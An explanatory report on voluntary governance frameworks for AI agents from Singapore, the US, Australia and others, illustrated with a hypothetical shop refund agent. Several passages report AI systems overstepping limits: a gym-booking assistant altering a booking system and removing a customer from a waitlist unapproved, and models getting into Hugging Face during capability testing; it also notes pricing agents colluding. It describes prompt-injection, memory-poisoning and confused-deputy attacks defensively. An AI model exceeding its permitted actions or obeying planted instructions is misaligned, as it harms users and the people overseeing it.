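# Nonbinding governance frameworks for AI agents: what they contain, how the public is consulted, and who uses them

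## What a nonbinding framework for AI agents is

A nonbinding framework for AI agents is published guidance on building or using them that creates no legal duty of its own and carries no penalty for ignoring it. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans several steps and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal. Governments, international bodies, professional associations and research institutes have issued such guidance, most of it in 2026. One of the most detailed frameworks comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's digital industries. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and expanded it in May.

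AI agents have their own guidance because they can take actions. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person can still decide whether to believe it, but an agent may have already acted on the same mistake, for example by sending money.

### An agent that handles refunds

A shop might put an agent in charge of refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photo. The agent looks up the order in the shop's database, decides that the customer qualifies under the refund policy, refunds $40 through the payment system and emails a confirmation. An ordinary chatbot could have explained the policy, but a member of staff would have had to do the rest.

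The lookup, the payment and the email all go through tools, which are connections that let the model act on other software. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to a tool, the surrounding software carries it out. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists writing to a database, controlling a device and performing a transaction among its examples. How much damage an agent can do depends largely on which tools it has and how freely it can use them.

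Tools also make an old weakness in language models more dangerous. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a message, file or web page, hoping the model will treat it as a command. Suppose the kettle photo contains small print stating that a supervisor has approved a refund of $4,000. A chatbot that accepted this would only write a foolish reply, but the refund agent might pay the money. It might also leak customer records. IMDA warns that injected text can manipulate an agent into disclosing or altering the data it can access.

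Problems can also arise without an attacker. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, assigned to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold.

The guidance distinguishes developers, which build the model or the agent product, from deployers, which put the agent to work, whether they built it or bought it. Here the shop is the deployer. If it bought the agent from a software company that pays an AI laboratory for the model, the software company and the laboratory are both developers. IMDA lists more roles, with separate entries for model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool suppliers, deployers and end users, and notes that one organisation can hold several. A shop that wrote its own refund agent would be both system provider and deployer.

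### What "nonbinding" means

A framework is nonbinding if nobody breaks the law merely by ignoring it, however strongly it is worded. In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten practices for handling incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The agencies present all ten practices as voluntary, so the ninth, "Notify Government", is advice, although the same words in a statute would head a reporting duty.

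Summaries of voluntary guidance often use stronger verbs than the guidance itself, though this doesn't change the legal position. IMDA mostly writes that organisations "should" or "should consider" doing something. The announcement of the framework by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), referred to measures that organisations "need to put in place". In Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird used "must" in describing what organisations tell their users.

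Unlike a nonbinding framework, a statute binds everyone within its scope, including people who have never read it, and a court or regulator can enforce it. Technical standards are harder to distinguish from guidance because companies usually adopt both by choice, but standards are more precise. A standard specifies something closely enough that two companies can build to it separately and have their products work together, or that an inspector can check a product against it. One example is OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting software limited access to an account. IMDA cites its integration into the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting agents to tools. IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short and clear is sensible, but two competent engineers could follow it and build quite different things.

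Guidance can be a step toward a standard. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the US agency NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards work.

Certification adds an outside examiner, who checks a product or organisation against set criteria and vouches for the result. Companies use Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework that Conventus Law lists among the country's nonbinding instruments, to assess their own systems, so it falls short of certification. When a company announces that it follows a voluntary framework, it may likewise be the only one that has checked.

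A framework is written by someone other than the organisation that is supposed to follow it, which distinguishes it from a company's own promises. For example, Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, gives users factsheets stating that its agents do not make decisions on hiring or promotion. Workday set this limit itself and can change it, unless it has put the promise in a contract.

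Bird & Bird's lawyers state that compliance with the Singapore framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That liability comes from other laws, not from the framework. If the refund agent emails one customer's address and order history to another, data-protection law applies to the leak whether or not the shop follows IMDA's recommendations. Ignoring the recommendations would not in itself break any rule. Even a shop that followed all of them would not automatically be excused for the leak, although a court might consider how careful it had been, which is one way guidance gains legal weight.

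The document is nonbinding, but the reader is still liable under other rules. IMDA writes that deployers and the people overseeing agents "remain accountable". The lawyers added the word "legally", which accurately describes existing law, though an agency cannot create a liability by putting that word into a voluntary guide.

One borderline case on the lawyers' list of nonbinding Singaporean documents is a set of proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions, which set out regulatory expectations. A bank has reason to take these more seriously than general advice to business, even if neither document is law. Documents labeled "nonbinding" can therefore differ in how much practical pressure they put on organizations.

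### The Singapore framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, said it was meant for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they develop the agents in-house or use another party's product. The framework builds on an older IMDA framework for AI in general, whose second edition dates from 2020. Most of the earlier advice carries over, and the new document focuses on what changes when the software can act.

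IMDA calls the framework a living document. Version 1.0 is dated 22 January, the day it launched, and version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026. IMDA updated the text again on 5 June, so two copies marked "1.5" may differ. Version 1.5 drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and expanded the document from about thirty pages to more than fifty. In a summary for clients, the law firm Baker McKenzie highlighted new material on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers and people's tendency to over-trust automation. Much of the extra length consists of case studies in which companies and government agencies describe their own deployments.

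Both versions arrange their advice under the same four headings, which IMDA calls dimensions:

1. *Assess and bound the risks upfront*: the organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then limits the tools, data and freedom the agent receives.
2. *Make humans meaningfully accountable*: it divides responsibility among its own teams and its suppliers, and chooses the checkpoints at which a person must approve before the agent continues.
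3. *Implement technical controls and processes*: it builds in safeguards during development, tests the agent before release, then introduces it gradually and keeps watching it.
4. *Enable end-user responsibility*: it tells users what the agent can do and how it handles their data, and trains employees to supervise agents without losing the skills to do the work themselves.

For the shop, the first heading might mean capping refunds at $100 in the payment system itself, and the second, sending larger ones to a manager. IMDA expects organisations to repeat the sequence. If the shop notices something odd while monitoring in March, it should reopen its January risk assessment.

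### Other issuers and their readers

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies have yet to make the change. The "SI agents" in the October practices are AI agents under the new name. NIST, NSA and CISA define them as systems that receive information, interact with an environment and act autonomously toward a goal, typically a generative model together with software that gives it tools. A refund agent fits this definition.

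Security agencies have written much of the official guidance. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, published on New Zealand's site as NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The version on the site of the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, has advice to consider other ways to handle a repetitive task, such as dropping a low-value process. In September the Directorate added guidance on "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December.

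The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct in 2023 for organisations developing any kind of advanced AI, not only agents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the scheme, now in version 2.0, through which organisations report how they apply the code.

Organisations outside government have started writing guidance for particular fields. Gleeson (2026), in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*, reported on 16 October that the association, which represents US doctors, had released a framework. In August, the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published a guide for state and local government. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and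 keep an accessible audit trail.

Within state and local government, Cressman's playbook addresses only those who build agents for non-experts, such as an agency making a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. It does not cover an agency that merely buys a general-purpose chat tool for its staff. Cressman is unusually frank that the playbook is voluntary, calling its recommendations "goals to strive for". Cressman advises builders who cannot meet them all to start with those most relevant to their agent's risks, record what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps later.

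| Date | Issuer | Document or programme | Readers or field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 onwards | G7 and OECD | Hiroshima Process code of conduct and reporting framework | Organisations developing advanced AI |
| February 2026 | NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Industry groups working on standards and protocols |
| 1 May 2026 | NCSC-NZ and five partner agencies | Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | Organisations designing, developing, deploying or operating agents |
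| 19 August 2026 | Urban Institute | Responsible Agentic AI Playbook | Builders of agents for non-experts, especially in state and local government |
| September 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate | Agentic AI harnesses | Organisations adopting agents |
| October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Key practices for incidents | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents |
| October 2026 | American Medical Association | Governance framework for agentic AI | Health care |
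| 9 November 2026 | NIST | Draft catalogue of attacks and defences | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems |

The Singapore framework and the joint guidance of May are clearly meant for organisations like the shop with the refund agent. The October practices are less clearly meant for it. The three US agencies wrote them mainly for organisations running highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and added only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. Two documents about "AI agents" can have almost no readers in common, so a difference between them isn't necessarily a disagreement.

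### Whether Singapore's was the first

Singapore announced its framework as a world first, and the claim quickly became broader. MDDI's headline describes it as the first framework to include a "comprehensive guide for enterprises to deploy Agentic AI responsibly". The Bird & Bird note, current as of the following day, calls it the "world's first governance framework specifically designed to address agentic AI systems".

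The footnotes to version 1.0 show that, contrary to the lawyers' version, other organizations had published on the governance or security of agents before IMDA did. IMDA cites the World Economic Forum's 2025 report *AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance* for its distinction between what an agent is able to do and how freely it decides. It adapted its description of agentic systems from a draft on securing them by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, and its diagram of an agent's components partly from the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework of GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency. OpenAI's paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* appeared even earlier, in December 2023, and proposed limiting what agents can do, requiring human approval for some actions and keeping the ability to shut an agent down.

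The ministry's own wording is easier to defend. OpenAI is a company writing about its own business, the World Economic Forum is not a government, and the Cyber Security Agency's document was a consultation draft that covered only security. IMDA issued a finished government guide for ordinary businesses that covered staff training and the division of responsibility as well as security. None of the earlier documents did quite that, though GovTech's framework comes close enough that the claim depends heavily on the word "comprehensive". IMDA's guide was new mostly in how it combined existing material, and IMDA describes its own work as collating current best practices.

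## How the frameworks describe an agentic system

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as IMDA acknowledges in its framework. Version 1.0 describes agentic systems as systems that use AI agents to plan across several steps towards specified objectives, which is circular unless "agent" is explained separately. IMDA describes agents by their usual features, planning and acting over several steps towards a goal, and gives searching the web and creating files as examples of actions.

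Software agents existed long before language models, and some still run on fixed rules. IMDA's framework covers only agents that use a language model to make decisions.

### The six components

An agent shares three components with simpler applications that use a language model. The *model* interprets what the user wants, reasons about it and produces a response; IMDA calls it the agent's "brain". *Instructions* are commands in ordinary language that set out the agent's role, abilities and limits. The refund agent's instructions might require it to pass any refund above $100 to a manager. *Memory*, which not every agent has, is information that the system stores and makes available to the model, such as a record that the same customer reported another cracked kettle in May.

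A prompt injection could override a $100 limit set in the instructions, so the limit is safer as a cap in the payment system, which applies regardless of what the model writes.

Three more components let an agent carry out longer tasks. *Planning and reasoning* is the model's ability to produce a series of steps, which developers usually train into it. A model can hallucinate (make things up) at this stage too and produce a bad plan, such as paying before looking for the order. *Tools* connect the agent to other systems. IMDA warns that an agent may call a tool that does not exist or give a real one the wrong input. For the shop, a wrong input could mean a refund of $400 instead of $40.

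*Protocols* are standard ways for agents to communicate. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Because protocols make it easy to use strangers' tools, they also expose agents to outside risks. In IMDA's example, someone connects an agent to an untrusted server through the Model Context Protocol, and code on that server copies the user's data out.

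### Several agents working together

Organisations often split a job between several agents, so that each can specialise and they can work in parallel. IMDA lists three common patterns, which it adapted from material by Amazon Web Services:

- *Sequential*: agents work one after another, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input. In the shop, one agent might read the complaint, another check it against the refund policy and another make the payment.
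- *Supervisor*: one agent coordinates specialised agents under it. It might receive every complaint and pass damaged goods to one specialist and late deliveries to another.
- *Swarm*: agents work at the same time and hand over to one another when needed. A delivery agent that comes across a damaged parcel could pass the case straight to the refund agent.

When agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake can easily spread to those after it. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent in a supply chain makes up an inventory figure, and the agents after it order too much or too little stock. A group of agents can also go wrong without any one of them making an obvious mistake. In another IMDA example, factory agents that manage machines and inventory give one machine or resource too much priority while coordinating to meet production goals, which causes an unplanned bottleneck.

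### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same components can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA describes this difference in terms of action-space, the range of actions an agent has permission to take, and autonomy, the degree to which it can decide when and how to act towards its goal. IMDA takes this distinction from the World Economic Forum.

An agent's action-space depends mainly on its tools. Some tools work only in a sandbox, a closed environment where nothing the agent does can affect another system. Others connect to the organisation's own databases or to third-party services. Action-space also depends on whether the agent can write to a system or only read from it. For example, an agent that can only look up orders has a smaller action-space than one that can also change them.

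An agent's autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent following a detailed procedure has few decisions to make, while one told to use its own judgement can draw up its own plan.

An agent can have a wide action-space but little autonomy. For example, the shop could let its refund agent make payments but require it to follow a strict script. An agent can also have high autonomy and a narrow action-space. The shop could ask a research agent to find out why so many kettles arrive cracked and let it choose its own method, but give it no power to change anything.

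Limits on an agent's action-space are usually more dependable than limits on its autonomy. A deployer can enforce action-space limits in software by removing a tool, but autonomy limits often rely on written instructions, which a model can misinterpret.

The weak point in this scheme is the word "permission", since an agent may be able to do more than anyone meant to allow. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The booking system accepted both actions, although neither was formally in the assistant's action-space.

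In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a more serious case. While OpenAI was testing the maximum cyber capability of several models, the models got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models. A deployer that wants to know an agent's action-space therefore has to check both the list of tools and what the surrounding systems will let the agent do.

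### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA divides human involvement into four levels, citing work on autonomy published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

| Level | What the person does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | A clerk approves the lookup, the refund and the email separately |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves every refund but not every lookup |
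| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in when something fails | A manager approves refunds above $100 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task, but may audit it afterwards | A manager reviews a sample of refunds every Friday |

The names can mislead, because a person approves fewer steps under "agent operates, human approves" than under "agent and human collaborate". The boundary between the two levels also depends on which steps the deployer considers "significant" and which "critical". IMDA's example of a significant step is making a payment, and its example of a critical step is making a payment above a set amount. If the shop set that amount at $5, nearly every refund would need approval at both levels, making them hard to tell apart in practice.

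The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses three categories in interim guidance from August 2026: human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. Carl Heaton of the consultancy Steelwise summarised them for businesses in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026), describing a scale on which some agents only suggest and a person acts, some act with a person approving each step, and some act entirely alone.

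The first two would both fall under Singapore's "agent proposes, human operates", or close to it. The shop's agent with a $100 threshold has no obvious place in the British scheme as Heaton describes it, because a person is involved but doesn't approve each step. The gap may come from Heaton's summary, a consultant's paraphrase of guidance that the Centre plans to replace.

The phrase "human in the loop" can still be ambiguous. Heaton's summary appears to use it for agents that only make suggestions, while IMDA uses it for a person who approves an agent's work at selected checkpoints. A shop's contract with its supplier would be clearer if it listed the actions that must wait for a person instead of promising a "human in the loop".

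### The American definitions

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for evidence on the security of agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software", which gives the model tools to take "a range of discretionary actions". A larger system may contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

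NIST's description has fewer parts than Singapore's. It doesn't list memory, instructions and protocols separately, so a reader has to count them as scaffolding. NIST uses "discretionary" largely as IMDA uses "autonomy", to mean that the model must have some choice about what to do. NIST adds that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight, but a system with plenty of oversight still fits the definition.

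NIST then limited its request to evidence about systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which it calls affecting "external state". It did not want general evidence about chatbots, or about systems that retrieve documents to help answer a question, unless someone had set them up to act autonomously. A system can fall outside this scope and still be an agent.

The October joint practices repeat the two sentences about scaffolding and sub-agents almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". But NIST, NSA and CISA dropped the condition about persistent outside changes. The broader scope suits a document about training and evaluation, where an agent might misbehave entirely inside a test environment.

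Other official definitions put more emphasis on agents acting without people. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which introduces the six agencies' guidance of May, describes agents that rely on language models to reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention. On a strict reading, this excludes an agent that needs a clerk's approval for every step, although such an agent is on the first of Singapore's four levels. The agencies are very unlikely to have meant to exempt it, because a clerk can approve a fraudulent refund and the agent still has access to customer records while it waits for approval.

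According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, Australia's guidance for its own government agencies defines agentic AI as systems that perceive and interpret their environment, maintain an internal state, reason about objectives and act autonomously "within defined permissions and constraints". That last condition reads more like a rule for agents than a description of them, since the gym assistant was still an agent when it broke the booking rules. The "internal state" is also hard to match with Singapore's list, where memory is optional, unless the running record of the current task counts as one.

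### The harness

The Australian Signals Directorate has paid more attention than most issuers to the software around the model. In an update of 13 July, it described a harness as the layer that handles planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). "Harness" means much the same as NIST's "scaffolding". The Directorate chose "harness" over "agent framework" and "orchestration layer" to stress that capability comes from the whole engineered system, not the model alone, although its definition of a harness also uses the term "orchestration layer".

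Its main claim is that a good harness can matter as much as the model inside it. The Directorate cites results on CyberGym, a benchmark of cyber security skills, but gives no scores. It concludes that mid-range models in a capable harness can perform about as well as the best models. One of its examples is Microsoft's MDASH, a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. The agents find software vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Microsoft reports that MDASH helped its researchers find flaws in Windows.

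The claim is plausible, but the evidence in the update comes from cyber security, where a harness can often test whether an attack works. The Directorate also consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its list of example harnesses includes one from each. A harness might help the refund agent less, because there is no equally clear way to check whether a customer is telling the truth.

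Singapore's IMDA treats planning as something the model does, while the Australian Signals Directorate lists it among the functions of the harness. Both descriptions can be accurate for the same product, since the model writes the plan and the harness may decide when to ask for one, how to check it and whether to try again. But a company that attributes planning only to the model might retest its agent after changing the model and skip the test after updating the harness. On the Australian account, either change could alter what the agent can do.

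The July update was mostly about using harnesses for defence. The later guidance is broader. Its stated aim, according to Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, is to help readers understand how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk. The Directorate also urges organisations to put controls in the harness to address prompt injection, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. If no model can reliably ignore planted commands, the software around it has to limit what those commands can achieve.

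It is not always clear who is responsible for an agent's tools and harness. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI companies, treats providers of tools and harnesses as a separate group from "developers", a term it reserves for the companies that develop the underlying models. A document that covers only developers and deployers can leave a harness provider unsure which advice to follow.

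### Four hard cases

The results below apply three of the definitions to four systems that are hard to classify. IMDA discusses computer-use agents by name. The other classifications are inferences from the wording.

| System | IMDA, version 1.0 | NIST, January request | NIST, NSA and CISA, October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow with one model call | Not an agent | Not an agent system | Not an agent |
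| Read-only research agent with wide discretion | Agent with high autonomy and a small action-space | Fits the definition, but probably outside the request | Agent |
| Computer-use agent | Agent with a very large action-space | Agent system, within the request | Agent |
| Agent that starts other agents | Several agents, each with its own limits | One system with sub-agents | One system with sub-agents |

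For the fixed workflow, suppose the shop writes an ordinary program that sends each email to a language model, asks whether the refund request is valid, and pays $40 if the answer is yes. The model plans nothing and has no tools, because the program makes the payment, so this system falls outside all three definitions. Text hidden in an email could still change the model's answer from no to yes, so the shop needs a limit on total payments whether or not any guidance on agents applies. Chaining three such calls would start to resemble Singapore's sequential pattern, and whether each call counted as an agent would depend on how much the model decided in it.

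The definitions differ on whether the research agent counts as an agent. It searches the web, reads the shop's order records, chooses its own lines of inquiry and writes a report. IMDA would clearly count it, since it lists web searching as an example of an action. The research agent also meets the October definition. But it makes no lasting change to any outside system, so a respondent to NIST in January could reasonably have left it out.

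A company that used NIST's limit to decide which systems need agent controls would wrongly leave this one out. A malicious web page could instruct the agent to include customers' addresses in its next search query. The agent would then send the data to an outside server, even though it has no permission to write to a database. A leak could arguably count as a persistent outside change, but NIST's wording is unclear on this. Singapore's approach largely avoids the ambiguity because it includes read access in the action-space. The useful controls for this agent restrict which records it can read and which sites it can contact, since requiring approval before every database write would not prevent the leak.

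Every definition covers computer-use agents, which operate a computer and browser much as a person does. Their action-space is hard to measure. Such an agent may have only one tool, but IMDA points out that it can take any action a person could take with the same computer and browser. The distinction between reading and writing is also hard to enforce, because one click may open a page and the next may submit an order. Removing tools would do little to limit this kind of agent, so the shop has to restrict the accounts the agent can log in to and the websites it can reach.

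An agent that starts other agents can be counted separately from them or together with them as one system. IMDA discusses the limits and capabilities of each agent, while the American definitions treat the whole group as one system. Suppose the shop's main agent starts one agent that can read customer records and another that can send email. A separate check of each would find only the access its task requires, even though together they can email the customer list to a stranger. The shop would be more likely to catch this by reviewing the whole system, but it would still need to look at each agent to decide which permission to remove.

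Human involvement becomes harder to describe as well. If a clerk approves the main agent's plan and that agent then starts twenty others whose actions the clerk never sees, the clerk is collaborating with one agent and, at most, observing the rest. IMDA's supervisor pattern covers an agent that coordinates specialists, but its description does not specify whether the supervisor may create new ones during a task. The deployer has to decide that, whether a new agent needs its own approval, and whether it may have the same access as the agent that started it.

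## How organisations are told to assess and limit risk beforehand

IMDA advises organisations to compare an agent's risks with its benefits before building or buying it, and to ask whether the task suits an agent. An ordinary program with fixed rules is sometimes the better choice. For example, a shop that refunds every broken item under $20 doesn't need a model to approve those refunds.

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood (the probability that something goes wrong) and impact (how bad the result would be). It lists factors that raise or lower each, but gives no formula for combining them.

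### Five types of harm

IMDA names five kinds of bad outcome:

- *Erroneous actions*: the agent does the wrong thing, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code.
- *Unauthorised actions*: the agent exceeds its permitted scope, for instance by skipping an approval that company policy requires.
- *Biased or unfair actions*: the agent treats groups of people unfairly, for example when it helps to choose suppliers, award grants or hire staff.
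- *Data breaches*: the agent exposes or wrongly alters sensitive data, either because an attacker exploited it or because it did not recognise the data as sensitive.
- *Disruption to connected systems*: the agent damages or overloads other software, for example by deleting a company's live code.

One event can belong to several types. If hidden text in the kettle photo causes the refund agent to pay $4,000, the payment is both erroneous and unauthorised. Bias is easier to miss because no single refusal would look wrong. For example, the agent might give more weight to fluent complaints than to clumsy ones, so that customers writing in a second language get fewer refunds.

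### What makes an agent riskier

Five factors affect impact. The first is the domain, meaning how much error the work can tolerate, since a payment has to be more accurate than a summary of an internal meeting. The second is access to sensitive data, which is riskier if the agent's memory lasts between sessions. The third is access to external systems, which the agent could leak data to or flood with requests. The fourth is the scope of the agent's actions, including whether it can write or only read, and how many tools it has. The last is reversibility. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting but can't unsend an email to a customer, and a mistaken sale may create obligations even if the database entry is easy to delete.

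In version 1.0, IMDA listed the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to external systems as factors that affect the likelihood of harm. Version 1.5 added the complexity of the whole system and whether an outside party provides or operates the agent.

Access to external systems counts towards both impact and likelihood, because an agent can do more damage if it sends data out and is more likely to encounter a prompt injection if it takes data in.

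Outside provision is harder to classify as a factor in likelihood. IMDA is concerned that the deployer may have little visibility into a supplier's agent or control over it. A supplier's agent might make fewer mistakes than one the deployer built itself, but the deployer would find it harder to tell. The estimate of likelihood therefore becomes less certain, but not necessarily higher.

### Risks from several agents

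Version 1.5 also has a new section on systemic and multi-agent risks. One of these is agent sprawl, in which an organisation creates agents faster than it tracks them. Staff may no longer know where an agent came from, and older agents may not work properly with newer ones.

Agents that work well alone can also fail together. In miscoordination, they communicate badly or interpret the same request differently. If a customer writes "please sort out my broken kettle", one of the shop's agents might send a replacement while another issues a refund. In conflict, agents pursue incompatible goals, like the refund and revenue agents described earlier. In collusion, agents behave as if they had an agreement, although nobody told them to. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different companies that watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones. Researchers have studied this in older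 pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models.

Testing each agent separately would miss much of this. IMDA warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as agents are added. If each agent can take any of ten actions, three agents can produce 1,000 combinations and six can produce a million. Collusion is even harder to catch, because the shop can't inspect a competitor's agent. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems bring new kinds of risk.

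### Threat modelling and taint tracing

The factors describe an agent in general terms, while in threat modelling the assessor works out, step by step, how an attacker could compromise a particular system. IMDA's examples of common threats include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory. Writing each threat as a sequence of actions helps the organisation see where it could interrupt the attack.

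For complicated systems, IMDA suggests taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through the system. The shop would start with the kettle photo, because a stranger supplied it. The model reads the photo, so any text in it may affect the model's decision, the amount it sends to the payment system, the confirmation email and any note it saves about the customer.

The price in the order database, however, came from the shop. The payment system can check each refund against it, which would stop a $4,000 refund on a $40 kettle. The saved note is easier to overlook. If it records that a supervisor approved this customer's claims, the agent may rely on it next month, after the photo is gone.

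For the details, IMDA refers readers to a draft from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The later version, *Securing Agentic AI*, is dated 17 June 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, the later version recommends assessing the system's level of autonomy and modelling threats, with taint tracing as a complement.

### Limits on what the agent can do

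Once an organisation has chosen a task, IMDA suggests three kinds of limit. Under least privilege, the agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest documentation may not need to search the web. Fixed step-by-step procedures restrict the agent's autonomy. To limit damage, the agent runs in a contained environment with limited access to networks and data, particularly when it executes code, and the organisation keeps a way to take it offline.

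An organisation can lower an agent's assessed risk by limiting its scope, autonomy and access to data, which are largely design choices. An agent that looks too risky in the first draft may be acceptable after the organisation removes two of its tools.

One of IMDA's case studies comes from Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC. Its agents read tax filings, property documents and similar papers, then draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, each does a narrow job such as extracting figures, and none can decide whether to accept a client. The bank's reviewers check the memo. These limits greatly reduce the harm a bad memo can do, but a leak of the tax filings would be just as serious.

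By default, the drug company MSD allows agents built into other companies' software to act only within that software. The supplier has presumably tested the agent there, but perhaps nobody has tested what it does in another company's system.

IMDA gives reasons both for and against splitting work among several agents. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, it recommends several narrow agents over one "all-powerful" agent. Splitting the work limits what each agent can reach, but it also makes the system more complex, which IMDA counts as a reason to expect more failures. The shop has good reason to separate refunds from staff records, since the two jobs have little to do with each other. It would gain much less from splitting a single refund among five agents.

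### Identity and delegation

Organisations use accounts and permissions to trace what their employees did, and IMDA wants them to do the same for agents. Each agent should have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, linked to the person, department or supervising agent responsible for it. Records should show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user. Version 1.5 adds that a central system should issue and track these identities, which is also IMDA's main remedy for agent sprawl.

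An agent's permissions should be narrow and temporary, and it should not be able to pass them on. IMDA also gives the rule of thumb that users should not be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who is not allowed to open payroll records should not be able to see them by asking an agent. The organisation should record each delegation clearly.

This rule leaves a gap because IMDA also lets an agent have permissions based on its own role. The refund agent can make payments that the customers who write to it cannot make themselves. A customer who deceives the agent can therefore use authority that nobody delegated to them.

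Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy". NCSC-NZ and its partners illustrate it with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. The agencies recommend checking authority at each request, since a permission that was appropriate at start-up may not remain so. They also recommend denying access to any agent missing from a trusted registry and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

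IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle agents well. Most set permissions in advance, but an agent may need different permissions as its task changes. Most also assume that each account belongs to one person, which doesn't suit an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If a manager and a clerk share a meeting assistant, it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply when the assistant recalls information. Similar problems arise when agents start other agents and authority passes down a chain.

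Engineers are still extending existing standards to cover some of these cases. On 4 November 2026 a Singaporean MP raised the subject of a national digital identity infrastructure in Parliament. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

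### A refund agent and a meeting summariser

Suppose the shop built its refund agent in-house, let it open only the order in dispute and capped each refund at $100. Suppose the shop also bought a meeting summariser from a supplier. The summariser transcribes every internal meeting, including those about pay and dismissals. It keeps the transcripts and posts a summary in a shared folder. The table applies IMDA's ten factors to both systems.

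| Factor | Refund agent | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact* | | |
| Domain | Payments, where errors cost money | Internal notes, where small errors rarely matter |
| Sensitive data | One customer's address and order at a time | Every meeting, with transcripts kept |
| Access to external systems | Payment provider and customers' email | Supplier's servers |
| Scope of actions | Reads orders, makes payments, sends emails | Reads speech, writes summaries |
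| Reversibility | Payments and emails are hard to take back | Summaries are easy to correct, leaks are not |
| *Likelihood* | | |
| Autonomy | Judges claims within a set policy | Chooses what to include |
| Task complexity | Several steps, including judging a photo | Mostly one step |
| Exposure to external systems | Anyone can send it text or images | Mostly hears staff |
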